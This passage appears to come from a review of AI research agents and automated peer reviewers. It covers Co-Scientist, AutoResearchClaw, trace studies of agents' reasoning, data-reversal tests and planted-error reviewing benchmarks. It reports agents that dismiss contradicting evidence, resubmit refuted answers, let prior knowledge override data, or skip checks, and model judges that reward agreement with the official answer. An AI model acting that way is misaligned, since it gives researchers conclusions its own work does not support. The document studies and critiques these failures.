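Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a was 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. But the proposal had predicted a selective effect on MOLM-13, which needed nearly ten times as much of the drug as the control. The argument for choosing KIRA6 therefore failed in the cells it was mainly about. One mutated line and one control are too few to show whether the underlying assumption is wrong. The review had called that assumption plausible but in need of careful investigation, and the problem emerged only in the experiment. The team now suggests that KIRA6 may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells, a new hypothesis formed after seeing the results.

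The researchers also tested seven drug combinations for synergy, meaning a greater combined effect than the drugs' separate effects would predict. Five were synergistic in the MOLM-13 cell line and three in KG-1a, but only two were synergistic in both. In a separate study of liver scarring, experts chose three top-ranked biological targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in small lab-grown liver tissues without poisoning the cells.

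People chose the problems, wrote the goals and selected which proposals to test. In the leukaemia study, writing the goal took an expert less than an hour and the final selection about three hours. The laboratory tests didn't compare high-ranked proposals with low-ranked ones, so they show that some of the system's proposals work but not that the tournament is good at finding them.

The third case compared a hypothesis with an existing but unpublished experimental result. Researchers at Imperial College London had discovered that certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species by using the tails of different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis after two days matched this finding.

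*New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system could draw on a 2023 paper by the same group, which already described this DNA taking phage tails to spread. The remaining step was therefore shorter than it first appeared. The magazine also quoted a specialist who said the liver drugs were already known to reduce scarring. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist relies on open-access literature and may miss important earlier work behind paywalls. For KIRA6, the system rated the novelty as moderate in its own review because other researchers had already explored the same protein as a target in leukaemia.

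In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) later connected Co-Scientist to a partly automated chemical reactor. Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make MXenes, a family of very thin materials, and the reactor produced a layered material with important structural similarities to them.

### Debating the results as well as the hypotheses

Co-Scientist's discussions mostly take place before an experiment. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a system of the same name that also runs computer experiments and writes the paper. The system holds one three-agent debate on hypotheses and another on results.

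In the first debate, an innovator proposes risky hypotheses, a pragmatist considers whether they can be tested with the available time and hardware, and a contrarian looks for weaknesses. A fourth agent, the synthesiser, reduces their output to two to four hypotheses that an experiment could refute. In the second debate, an optimist points out strong findings, a sceptic questions their statistical significance and looks for other explanations, and a methodologist checks reproducibility and whether test data leaked into training. The synthesiser then separates supported claims from unsupported ones before any writing begins.

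In the second debate, agents examine whether the conclusion follows from the results. For the damaged arithmetic paper from the first section, it would be the sceptic's job to notice that 10,000 extra training steps could explain the gap. Depending on the experimental results, the system may continue, adjust the experiment, or return to generating hypotheses with the failure on record. When it writes the paper, a program compares every number with the logged results and rejects the draft if a number in the abstract or results section has no match. This check stops invented figures but not faulty conclusions drawn from accurate ones.

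Liu and colleagues report that AutoResearchClaw outperformed an earlier system, AI Scientist v2, by 54.7% on 25 machine-learning topics, as judged by a model using a scoring guide. The two systems also differ in how they repair code and whether they learn from earlier runs, so this figure doesn't show how much the debates contributed. Measuring that requires a run with only the debates removed, and the evaluation does test each component separately. In another test, on ten topics, human intervention at a few important decisions worked better than full autonomy or human approval of every step.

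### Checks that miss the fault

An agent assigned to check a claim may not check the right thing. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) lists three verification failures: stopping before the task is finished, skipping some or all checks, and checking but reaching the wrong verdict. Co-Scientist's check on the ALS hypothesis resembles the second, because the agent confirmed a general fact about proteins without settling the specific claim.

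Outsiders often can't tell how much checking took place. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 runnable systems released code, but only 38% released random seeds or traces, the records of what the agents did. Without a trace, other researchers can run the program again but can't see whether an objection in the original run changed the conclusion. The survey also found that no LLM-era system has an externally validated check inside its loop. Co-Scientist's leukaemia experiments would not change that finding, because the experiments took place after the tournament had produced its ranking. Ding and colleagues add a caveat about how far their coders agreed, and with only 24 systems, reclassifying one would change a percentage by about four points.

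## Whether research agents use the evidence they gather

A trace can show what an agent did with a result, but few research systems release their traces. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) therefore ran their own agents on scientific tasks more than 25,000 times. They report that the agents often ignored evidence and seldom revised their hypotheses, and they infer that a better scaffold alone can't fix this. The traces contain clear cases of ignored evidence, but the percentages are harder to interpret than they look, and the experiments give little support to the inference about scaffolds.

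### Eight kinds of task

The tasks come from eight domains. In four of them, the route to the answer is known and the agent mainly has to carry it out, for instance by running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. In three others, the agent has to form and test hypotheses to work out the structure of a molecule from its spectra, the ions in a solution from chemical tests, or the layout of a hidden circuit from resistance measurements. The eighth, planning how to synthesise a molecule, falls between these two groups.

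Ríos-García and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each with two scaffolds, ReAct and tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its requests for tools in one stream of text. In tool calling, it sends the requests through a structured interface. Both scaffolds otherwise run the same loop, with no other agent to criticise the work. The model chooses an action, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the history, and this repeats until the model gives an answer.

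Sonnet 4.5 did best in most domains. With ReAct it solved every surface-construction task, but only 28% of the hardest ion-identification tasks.

### Turning a trace into a graph

To study how the agents reasoned, the team had Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of a sample of traces:

- A hypothesis is a claim about the answer that the agent could still revise.
- A test is any action that seeks new scientific information.
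- Evidence is whatever a tool returns.
- A judgement is the agent's interpretation of a result.
- A commitment is an answer that the agent refuses to revise although the evidence doesn't fully support it.

In another pass, the model drew arrows between the steps, such as "informs" from evidence to a judgement, or "contradicts" from a judgement to a hypothesis. The main text also counts updates as steps, but the labelling instructions define an update as an arrow from a hypothesis to its revised version.

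In one trace, Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify an unknown molecule and proposed an isopropyl ester. It tested this by simulating the ester's spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." An arrow marked "contradicts" leads from this judgement to the hypothesis, but the arrow that should come next, to a revised hypothesis, is missing. The agent attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the same ester as its final answer. A reviewer could hardly have helped by pointing out the contradiction, because the agent had already written it down.

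The team then searched the graphs for patterns. The table gives the share of traces that contain each one.

| Pattern | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | All traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 81% | 77% | 35% | 68% |
| No hypothesis revised at any point | 57% | 78% | 82% | 71% |
| Revision after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% | 26% |
| Hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% | 53% |
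| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% | 7% |

### What the percentages count

The 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused piece of evidence, so an agent that runs many tests has more chances to be counted. The labelling rules also make it easy for evidence to look unused. Everything a tool returns counts as evidence, even a confirmation that a file was saved. The rules allow no arrow from evidence straight to the next test, so an agent that reads a result and acts on it without comment seems to have ignored it. The labelling model was also instructed to leave out doubtful arrows.

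All this probably explains why the best model looks so bad on this measure. Sonnet 4.5 tended to make more tool calls than the other two. Agents also left evidence unused most often in domains with a known procedure (82%) and least often in those that required hypotheses (60%). We would expect the opposite if the measure mainly captured poor scientific reasoning.

Some of the unused evidence did matter. In another trace, Sonnet 4.5 obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct answer. It wrote that it would look through the list for suitable candidates, then simulated a molecule with 16 carbon atoms, even though every molecule on the list had 18.

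The 71% should be read cautiously for a different reason. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, and a routine simulation may not call for a hypothesis at all. Unresolved contradictions, as with the ester, are better evidence of failure. They appear in 23% of Sonnet 4.5's traces, 24% of GPT-4o's and 8% of GPT-OSS's. Similarly, the 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which nothing refuted the hypothesis, so it doesn't show how often agents revise their view when they should.

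The labels are probably decent. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the model's labels, and with one another 92.6% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.067 among the experts. This is less worrying than it looks, because they marked nearly every label as correct, which made chance agreement very high. An adjusted version of the measure gives 0.853. But the experts were checking labels that a model had already supplied, so they may well have overlooked missing arrows in the graph, and evidence is defined as unused when its arrow is missing.

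The appendix also gives conflicting rates of revision after refutation. For Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, the rates are 4% and 1% in its prose but 41% and 21% in its table, which fits the headline figures. Like any study of traces, this one covers only what the models wrote down, which may leave out some of what determined their answers.

### How much the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict which runs would succeed. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variance. The abstract attributes 41.4% to the base model, but the body of the paper attributes that figure to reasoning ability, which the team measured with separate questions in each domain. An appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning ability together, with 41.4% as the lower end of the interval. In all three accounts, the base model mattered far more than the scaffold.

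That is unsurprising, since the models differ a lot and the scaffolds very little. The 1.5% is also an average, in which the effects on different models partly cancel out. GPT-OSS solved none of the surface-construction tasks with ReAct and all of them with tool calling, and its score on machine-learning tasks rose from 0% to 80% with the same change. Formatting errors, which affected 41% of its traces, may explain much of the difference. Sonnet 4.5 did better with ReAct on some of the hypothesis-driven tasks. On medium-difficulty ion identification, it scored 46% with ReAct and 22% with tool calling. So even a small change of scaffold could make a large difference for a given model and task.

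The 1.5% figure covers agents' success but not how they handle evidence. The team drew graphs only for ReAct traces, because those contain explicit reasoning, so the graphs can't show whether the patterns depend on the scaffold. Experts who labelled 773 traces from both scaffolds by hand did find a difference in behaviour, marking 240 planning statements in Sonnet 4.5's ReAct traces and 34 in its tool-calling traces.

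Ríos-García and colleagues state as a limitation that they did not study debate or reviewer agents. Their results therefore describe what these models do when nobody objects. We can't tell from the study whether a reviewer would make an agent return to a result it had passed over, or whether the agent would ignore the reviewer too.

### Starting from part of an earlier run

A further experiment started agents partway through earlier runs. The team ran each task 15 times and kept the traces of successful and failed runs. A new agent then began with part of an old trace in its history, either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. The scaffold reran the old tool calls so that the actual state of the experiment matched that history.

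In tasks with a known procedure, such as training a model to predict a material's properties, inheriting one or two good steps was enough to raise the agent's success rate. When the task was to identify molecules or ions, inheriting the early steps didn't help, and success rose only when the agent inherited a nearly complete successful run. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that context can't make up for a weakness in the model. But the first steps in identifying a molecule are often routine, like requesting a spectrum, and most agents would have taken them anyway. A nearly complete run may contain the answer. Neither the early steps nor a nearly complete run gives the agent what a good critic would, which is a reason to doubt their conclusion.

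The abstract adds that the reasoning patterns persist even when agents are given nearly complete successful runs. The results reported for that experiment show that the agents succeeded more often in that condition, but not how they treated evidence.

The failed runs are more relevant to a review loop, because a reviser that receives a flawed draft is in a similar position to an agent that takes over a failed run, except that the reviser usually gets some criticism too. In the molecule and ion tasks, agents that took over a nearly complete failed run succeeded at most 12% of the time. This may be partly because the ion tasks provide a limited volume of solution, and repeating a failed run's tests would use some of it up.

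### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

A more direct test of whether an agent uses its evidence is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this with much newer models. Their main test uses 18 multiple-choice questions about published studies of gene activity in individual cells. For each question, they chose in advance a calculation that gives the answer the data support. They prepared three altered versions of the data files. One keeps the evidence but shuffles the order of cells and genes, one removes the evidence for the correct answer, and one reverses it so that the data support a different option.

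One question was which gene researchers used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The correct answer is PECAM1. Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence by deleting PECAM1 from the data, and reversed it by swapping its values with those of PAX7, another answer option. On the original data, all 16 runs by the various agents chose PECAM1. With the gene deleted, all 16 still chose it, and only three stated that the data couldn't settle the question. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and called PECAM1 "the only option left". After the swap, five runs changed to PAX7 and 11 kept PECAM1.

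During development, one agent discovered a swap in the data from a file name stored inside a compressed file. To keep the alterations hidden, the team rewrote every file, including the originals, in the same way. Answers changed no more often after shuffling alone than between two runs of the same agent.

Zhang and Li emphasise that 61% of runs followed the reversed evidence and 30% kept the old answer. In the remaining 9% or so, the agent chose something else or gave no usable answer. These figures cover the three Claude models that ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, with three runs per question each. They exclude the two GPT-5.6 models, which ran in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Biomni, a biology research agent that ran once per question on Claude Sonnet 5.

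| Agent | Correct on original data | Followed reversed evidence | Kept the old answer | Correct and responsive to both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 59% | 33% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 52% | 41% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 72% | 15% | 56% |
| The three Claude models together | 95% | 61% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 65% | 28% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 63% | 31% | 35% |
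| Biomni | 100% | 67% | 28% | 39% |

The agents' results are very similar, but 18 questions is a small set. For Opus 5.5, the 95% interval for following the reversed evidence is 39% to 80%.

The last column counts a run only if the agent answered correctly on the original data, followed the reversal, and either changed its answer or flagged the missing evidence after the withdrawal. Haiku 4.5, the least accurate of the agents, scores highest here, partly because it often changed its answer after a withdrawal without mentioning the missing evidence. If a run must flag the missing evidence to count, every agent's score falls to between 17% and 28%.

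### Ignoring the data, or distrusting them

Keeping the old answer can be reasonable, but most runs that did so never mentioned a conflict. PECAM1 is a well-known marker of endothelial cells, so a biologist who saw PAX7 in its place might well suspect a labelling error. Sonnet 5 reasoned this way about another question, concluding that a column of data "looks mis-annotated". When a reversal looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only slightly more often (67%).

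The Claude models got 83% of these questions right from the question and background alone, without the data. Zhang and Li therefore took ten questions that name genes and replaced every gene name with a code, in both the files and the text. The evidence stayed the same, but the agents could no longer recognise the genes.

| Claude models, ten gene questions | Real names | Coded names |
|---|---|---|
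| Correct without any data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |

The agents were therefore able to analyse the reversed data, but their prior knowledge of the genes seems to have overridden their findings. This is a worrying weakness in a research agent because results that contradict accepted knowledge are often the most important. On four synthetic genetics problems, where the agents had little to recall, their answers changed with the data about as consistently as they agreed across repeated runs on the same data. The agents' difficulty on these problems was analysing the data correctly.

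The multiple-choice format explains part of how the agents responded to withdrawn evidence. In 35% of the withdrawal runs, the Claude agents stated that the data couldn't settle the question, but in 84% of those cases they gave the old answer anyway, since they had to choose something. When Zhang and Li added the option that the data were insufficient, agents chose it in 57% of the withdrawal runs and never on intact data. The option did little when the evidence was reversed, since agents chose it only 6% of the time.

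Model judges did not catch the failure. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each read the question, the official answer and a shortened record of the agent's work, without knowing that the data had been altered. In comparisons between a run that followed the reversed evidence and one that didn't, the Opus judge scored the first higher only 12% of the time and the GPT judge only 10%, counting ties as half. Both mostly rewarded agreement with the official answer. Telling the judges that a matching answer is not enough and that the agent's own analysis must support it raised the figures to 83% and 73%.

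This suggests that the wording of a reviewer agent's task matters a great deal. A reviewer told to check whether a conclusion looks right may push an agent back towards the conventional answer. It is more likely to find the faulty step in the reasoning if it is told to check whether the analysis supports the conclusion, at least when it can see what the agent computed.

### Recording every change of belief

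If agents lose track of their evidence, a scaffold could make them record how they use it. In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) describe in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, an agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with a probability that it is true. The agent can change this probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and giving a reason. It can mark a hypothesis as supported once the probability reaches 0.8, or as refuted once it falls to 0.2. If the agent can't test a hypothesis further, it shelves the hypothesis and explains why. Nothing in the log can be deleted, so a human can later follow the whole history.

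The agents investigated which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces predicts to be most stable in three families of compounds, and why. In one run, an agent proposed a textbook explanation based on the arrangement of electrons and gave it a probability of 0.50. The evidence lowered this to 0.14. The agent then proposed a refined version at 0.58. When that fell to 0.18, it turned to other explanations. The trace about the ester contained no such revision.

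Takahara and Mizoguchi compared the protocol with an agent that makes and revises plans, using the same base model, GPT-5.5, and three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update followed a piece of evidence 78% of the time. Part of the difference comes from how updates were measured, because the protocol provides a tool for updating beliefs and the analysis counts each effective use of it as an update. The planning agent had no such tool and could have revised its beliefs without recording a probability.

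The comparison also covers only the process and doesn't test whether the protocol's final explanations were better than the planning agent's. The agents with the protocol checked their final rules by predicting the structures of compounds they had not yet examined, but there is no matching score for the planning agent.

The agent also chooses the probabilities itself and certifies that its own computations are trustworthy. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that this could mean either that the agent was confident only when it should have been or that it didn't test the hypotheses it favoured hard enough. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for support, so many of them could count as supported without new evidence.

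Under the protocol, only evidence attached to a hypothesis can change its probability. Refuting one hypothesis therefore doesn't automatically lower the probability of another that builds on it, and the agent has to notice the connection itself. If the arithmetic paper from the first section were in the registry, the agent could mark Conclusion 2 as refuted and leave the finding's probability at 0.9.

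Weaker models used the registry less well. In one of three runs with GPT-4.1, the agent entered three hypotheses and ran its computations but never attached a result to any hypothesis.

### Records that improved the answers

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) introduce EpiCompass in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*. It uses tasks where the agent chooses experiments to discover a hidden law, such as an altered law of gravitation, and its conclusion can be scored. Yu and colleagues examined failed runs of a ReAct agent on a small Gemini model. On each of two benchmarks, about a quarter of the failures came from the agent keeping a belief after recognising evidence against it. The agent also made claims that its own data didn't support, explored too few possibilities, or implemented a sound idea wrongly.

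EpiCompass keeps a tree of hypotheses. After each experiment, it checks every hypothesis against all the results so far and records whether each result supports the hypothesis, conflicts with it or is irrelevant. The model then divides its belief among the hypotheses. Suppose an agent's hypothesis is that the force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance, and it measures a force of 8 at one metre and 1 at two metres. The hypothesis predicted 2 at two metres, so EpiCompass records a conflict. It then adds a new hypothesis, that the force falls with the cube of the distance, as a branch of the old one, with a note that it resolves the conflict. The new hypothesis must also fit every earlier measurement.

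Whenever the agent proposes a hypothesis, the system generates four candidates and the model picks one based on how well it fits the evidence and whether it opens a new direction. When the agent first submits an answer, it gets the complete tree back and can confirm the answer, revise it or run more experiments. Its next submission is final.

EpiCompass did better than the alternatives on the main measure of all three benchmarks, with each of three base models. Compared with the best alternative in each case, it reduced error in predicting the motion of objects by up to 94.1% and raised accuracy on the other two benchmarks by a relative 21.0% and 19.9% at most. Yu and colleagues also report fewer unsupported claims and fewer failures to revise beliefs.

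So better records can go with better conclusions, although EpiCompass combines its records with extra candidates and a final check. Removing parts of the system suggested that belief updates, the choice among candidates and the final check each contributed. All methods were allowed the same number of experiments, but EpiCompass probably made more model calls than a plain ReAct agent. One of the alternatives also generated four candidates at a time, which makes it less likely that extra attempts explain the whole improvement. The Hypothesis Evolution Protocol was not among the alternatives, so the two kinds of record were not compared directly.

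These results count against the claim that scaffolds can't fix how a model handles evidence, since the scaffold changed while the base model stayed the same. But the tasks made conflicts between a claim and the evidence unusually easy to establish, because a formula makes a definite prediction for every experiment. Most research claims are less precise, and someone has to judge whether a result bears on them at all.

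Open research also has no hidden law to score answers against. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers and had the papers' original authors judge the results. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. Yu and colleagues cite the study in saying that agents may stick to their first hypothesis when the evidence suggests another explanation.

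## Automatic reviewers given papers with broken reasoning

The agents in the previous section often drew conclusions that their own results did not support. A research system that sends drafts to a reviewer agent relies on the reviewer to notice such errors. Dycke and Gurevych checked whether automatic reviewers do, with a test close to the one the first section proposed for the arithmetic paper. They damaged the reasoning in some copies of real papers, changed only the wording or layout of others, and compared the reviews. Broken reasoning had no significant effect on the reviews from any system they tested. Later studies with stronger models report much higher detection rates, at least for some kinds of error.

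### What makes a paper sound

Dycke and Gurevych divide an empirical paper into a method, results, conclusions and findings. They write $C(f)$ for the conclusions behind a finding $f$, and $R(c)$ for the results behind a conclusion $c$. Soundness then has a definition at each level:

- A finding $f$ is sound if and only if every conclusion in $C(f)$ is sound and these conclusions jointly support $f$.
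- A conclusion $c$ is sound if and only if every result in $R(c)$ is sound and these results jointly support $c$.
- A result is sound if and only if the method follows good scientific practice and could plausibly have produced it.

A paper is sound only if all its findings are. The definition also assumes that $C(f)$ and $R(c)$ contain nothing superfluous, so every finding is a linked argument and one broken link makes it unsound. The finding of the damaged arithmetic paper is unsound for this reason. The definition doesn't fit convergent arguments, where a finding could still hold without one of its conclusions.

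Dycke and Gurevych broke only two kinds of link in the papers, those between results and conclusions and those between conclusions and findings. A reader can mostly check these links from the paper alone, whereas judging a method takes knowledge of the field, and they did not want a reviewer to fail merely for lacking that knowledge. Their experiment therefore includes no faults that a reader would find in the methods section, such as the extra 10,000 training steps.

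### Planting the faults

GPT-4o-mini did most of the editing. It first extracted each paper's findings, conclusions and results, linked them, and ranked the findings by importance. It then damaged a claim connected to the most important finding and changed the paper's text, tables and captions to match. Another model call checked the new version, and if that version failed, the program moved on to the next finding.

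| Claim altered | What the edit does | Original | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Claims more than the conclusions support | A speech model outperforms text-only models and earlier speech models | It outperforms all existing models |
| Conclusion | Adds an outcome that no experiment produced | A training method raises accuracy on school word problems by 5% | It raises accuracy by 5%, with an even greater improvement of 7% also observed |
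| Result | Weakens or negates a result on which a conclusion depends | ChatGPT's consistency score is 0.907 | The score is 0.807 |

Edits to findings could also turn a correlation into a cause, or swap cause and effect.

The harmless edits changed about as much text as the damaging ones. One kind switched sentences between the active and passive voice, another switched between American and British spelling, a third added small language mistakes, and a fourth changed the spacing and moved captions and tables to the end of the paper.

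The final set had 133 papers from major conferences on AI and language processing, with 391 damaged versions and 540 harmlessly edited ones. The originals had all passed human peer review, so their reasoning was probably sound.

### The reviews barely changed

Dycke and Gurevych tested 12 automatic reviewers. Nine were ordinary models given either a general reviewing prompt or one that included the conference's guidelines. Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer were models fine-tuned on peer reviews. TreeReviewer was a multi-agent system that broke the review into a tree of questions.

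Each reviewer read the original paper and all its edited versions. For every edited version, the team measured how its review differed from the original's in the number of comments on the paper's reasoning, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. The average of these differences over all versions of one type is the average treatment effect (ATE). A reviewer that detects the broken reasoning should, on average, comment more on the reasoning, praise less, and give a lower score.

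None of the 12 reviewers responded significantly differently to damaging and harmless edits on any of the three measures. The closest was a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose tone differed with a p-value of 0.011. Correcting for the number of reviewers tested raised this to 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The reviews changed even when the edits to a paper were harmless. The overlap between the points in the old and new reviews ranged from 0.27 for DeepReviewer to 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 means identical content. If both reviews make ten points, they share between four and seven of them. Any effect of the broken reasoning therefore has to be distinguished from a lot of random variation.

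To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych expressed the effect of damage as a multiple of that variation:

$$z = \frac{|\mathrm{ATE}_{\text{damaged}} - \mathrm{ATE}_{\text{harmless}}|}{\sigma_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{harmless}}$ is the standard deviation of the changes after harmless edits. Suppose the damaged versions score 0.1 points lower than the originals on average, while the harmlessly edited ones score the same as the originals with a standard deviation of 0.8. Then $z$ is $0.1/0.8$, or 0.125.

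The team averaged $z$ over the three measures. Reviewer2 had the highest average at 0.126, followed by GPT-4.1 at 0.078 and TreeReviewer at 0.040. For comparison, the team built a simulated reviewer that already knew the fault, mentioned it in the review and lowered the score. It averaged 1.702, and its response to damage was significant on all three measures, so the method can detect a reviewer that reacts to every fault.

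### How much the missing effect shows

The ranking is weak evidence of which reviewer is better. Because the formula takes an absolute value, $z$ is positive even for a reviewer that ignores damage. If every version were an independent observation, chance alone would give about 0.05 with this many versions. The 12 reviewers averaged 0.057. Reviewer2 stands out, but the p-values for its three measures are between 0.15 and 0.64, and none is statistically significant.

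The gap between 0.126 and 1.702 also exaggerates how far the real reviewers fall short. The simulated reviewer paraphrased one existing review for every version of a paper, so its reviews hardly varied after harmless edits. That makes the denominator of $z$ small and $z$ large. A real reviewer that named every fault would write a new review for each version, so it would probably score well below 1.702.

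A null result from a test of this size rules out a large average effect but not a small one. By a rough calculation, the experiment would often miss a true shift of less than a fifth of a standard deviation. If a reviewer noticed one fault in ten and lowered its score by one standard deviation each time, its average score would fall by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the experiment would usually find no significant effect. The title's claim that automatic reviewers "fail to detect" faulty reasoning is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence, which measures average changes in reviews, not whether a reviewer ever named the fault.

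Dycke and Gurevych deliberately chose an average. A referee weighs many concerns and can reasonably leave out a minor one, so a missing comment isn't always a failure. This also makes the null result harder to interpret when the planted faults are mild. For example, a conclusion that a consistency score is fairly high may still hold if the score falls from 0.907 to 0.807.

Human experts also disagreed about the damage. Three language-processing researchers examined 92 damaged versions and judged that the edits harmed the soundness of 90.2% of them. But on versions that more than one of them examined, their agreement was only 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. For a yes-or-no question, that is equivalent to two people giving the same answer about 60% of the time. Some disagreements came from edits such as adding the word "significant", which could be a statistical claim or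 just emphasis.

The set-up may also have made the task harder than necessary. The team prompted the models for a full review in a conference's format without specifically telling them to check whether the conclusions followed from the results, though a similar instruction greatly improved model judges in Zhang and Li's experiment. The team also removed every appendix and cut off papers longer than a model's effective reading length, which may sometimes have hidden the evidence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and Reviewer2 runs on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

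### Counting the faults that reviews name

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) used the same damaged papers but tested whether the review named the planted fault. They excluded papers from one conference because their training data came from that conference, which left 115 papers with three damaged versions each. A model judge compared a description of the fault with the review's list of weaknesses and counted a detection only when it was highly confident of a match.

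Fang and colleagues' own system, ProReviewer, reads a paper section by section and keeps a log of the paper's claims, each marked as unverified, supported, weak or invalid, along with open questions and notes. After each section, the agent updates the log and decides what to read next. If the introduction claims that a method works across domains, the agent can check the experiments, find that they cover only one domain, and mark the claim as weak. Every strength or weakness in the final review has to cite entries in the log. The team trained an eight-billion-parameter model to work this way and compared it with six other systems.

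| Reviewer | Base model | Damaged finding | Damaged result | Damaged conclusion | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 24% | 29% | 27% | 27% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B | 9% | 26% | 27% | 21% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 20% | 26% | 19% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained | 12% | 16% | 22% | 17% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B | 10% | 16% | 20% | 15% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained | 3% | 2% | 9% | 5% |
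| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 1% | 1% | 4% | 2% |

TreeReview is the system that Dycke and Gurevych call TreeReviewer, here with a much larger model. So a multi-agent reviewer can name about a fifth of the planted faults. All three systems built on that larger model did worst on damaged findings, where the paper claims more than its conclusions support. A reviewer has to compare a claim with the rest of the paper to catch these, and ProReviewer keeps a log for that purpose. It caught 24% of them, twice the rate of the next best system.

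These rates are probably somewhat too high. People checked a sample of the judge's detections and found that 88% were correct. Some of the incorrect ones were standard remarks, such as a request to discuss generalisability, that happened to address the damaged claim. Fang and colleagues also don't report a detection rate for undamaged versions. A reviewer that flags every paper for overclaiming would match some of the damaged findings without detecting the damage.

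ProReviewer sometimes logged a paper's fault but left it out of the review. Other common failures were overlooking inconsistent numbers and mistaking the direction of cause and effect. In a human check of 172 log entries, 87.2% reflected the paper accurately. The errors included numbers taken from the wrong row or column of a table.

Reviews that scored higher on quality did not always find more faults. With the same base model, TreeReview averaged 0.55 out of 1 and AI-Scientist-v2 averaged 0.45 on a combined measure that covers how specific, well-supported and technically detailed a review is. However, TreeReview found slightly fewer of the planted faults. An author rating the two reviews for usefulness might easily prefer the one that missed the error.

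### Higher detection rates with stronger models

Before these experiments, some studies had reported useful error detection. Dycke and Gurevych discuss work by Tianmai Zhang and Neil Abernethy, in which GPT-4o-mini found about 40% of the errors in retracted papers, but argue that many such errors test what a model remembers. A model can spot a mistake in a standard formula without following the paper's argument, because it has seen the correct formula many times.

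Newer models do considerably better on this kind of test. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), Google tested its tool and several models on 26 retracted papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a single call. With only 29 errors, the exact rate is uncertain, and the model may have seen some of the retraction notices in training.

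Planted errors avoid the second problem, because nobody has written about them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, including wrong statistics, poor measures, unjustified causal claims and overly general conclusions. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting information that a reader would need. A model compared each system's comments with the list of planted errors, and Litvak spot-checked the matches.

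| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial tool | 57 | 305 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial tool | 30 | 125 |

Litvak adds that a group at the University of Chicago found similar results in eight other subject areas, where the best system detected 71.6% of the planted errors.

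GPT-5.5 wrote about 51 comments per paper and caught seven errors in each. Most of the other comments may well be correct, since the original papers had their own weaknesses, but nobody checked them. Litvak did not measure false alarms but reports that in practice the models often raise objections that are illogical or made up. An author who has to sort through 51 comments may dismiss the seven that matter. The number of comments doesn't fully explain how many errors a model catches, because GPT-5.5 without reasoning wrote nearly 200 more comments and caught five fewer errors.

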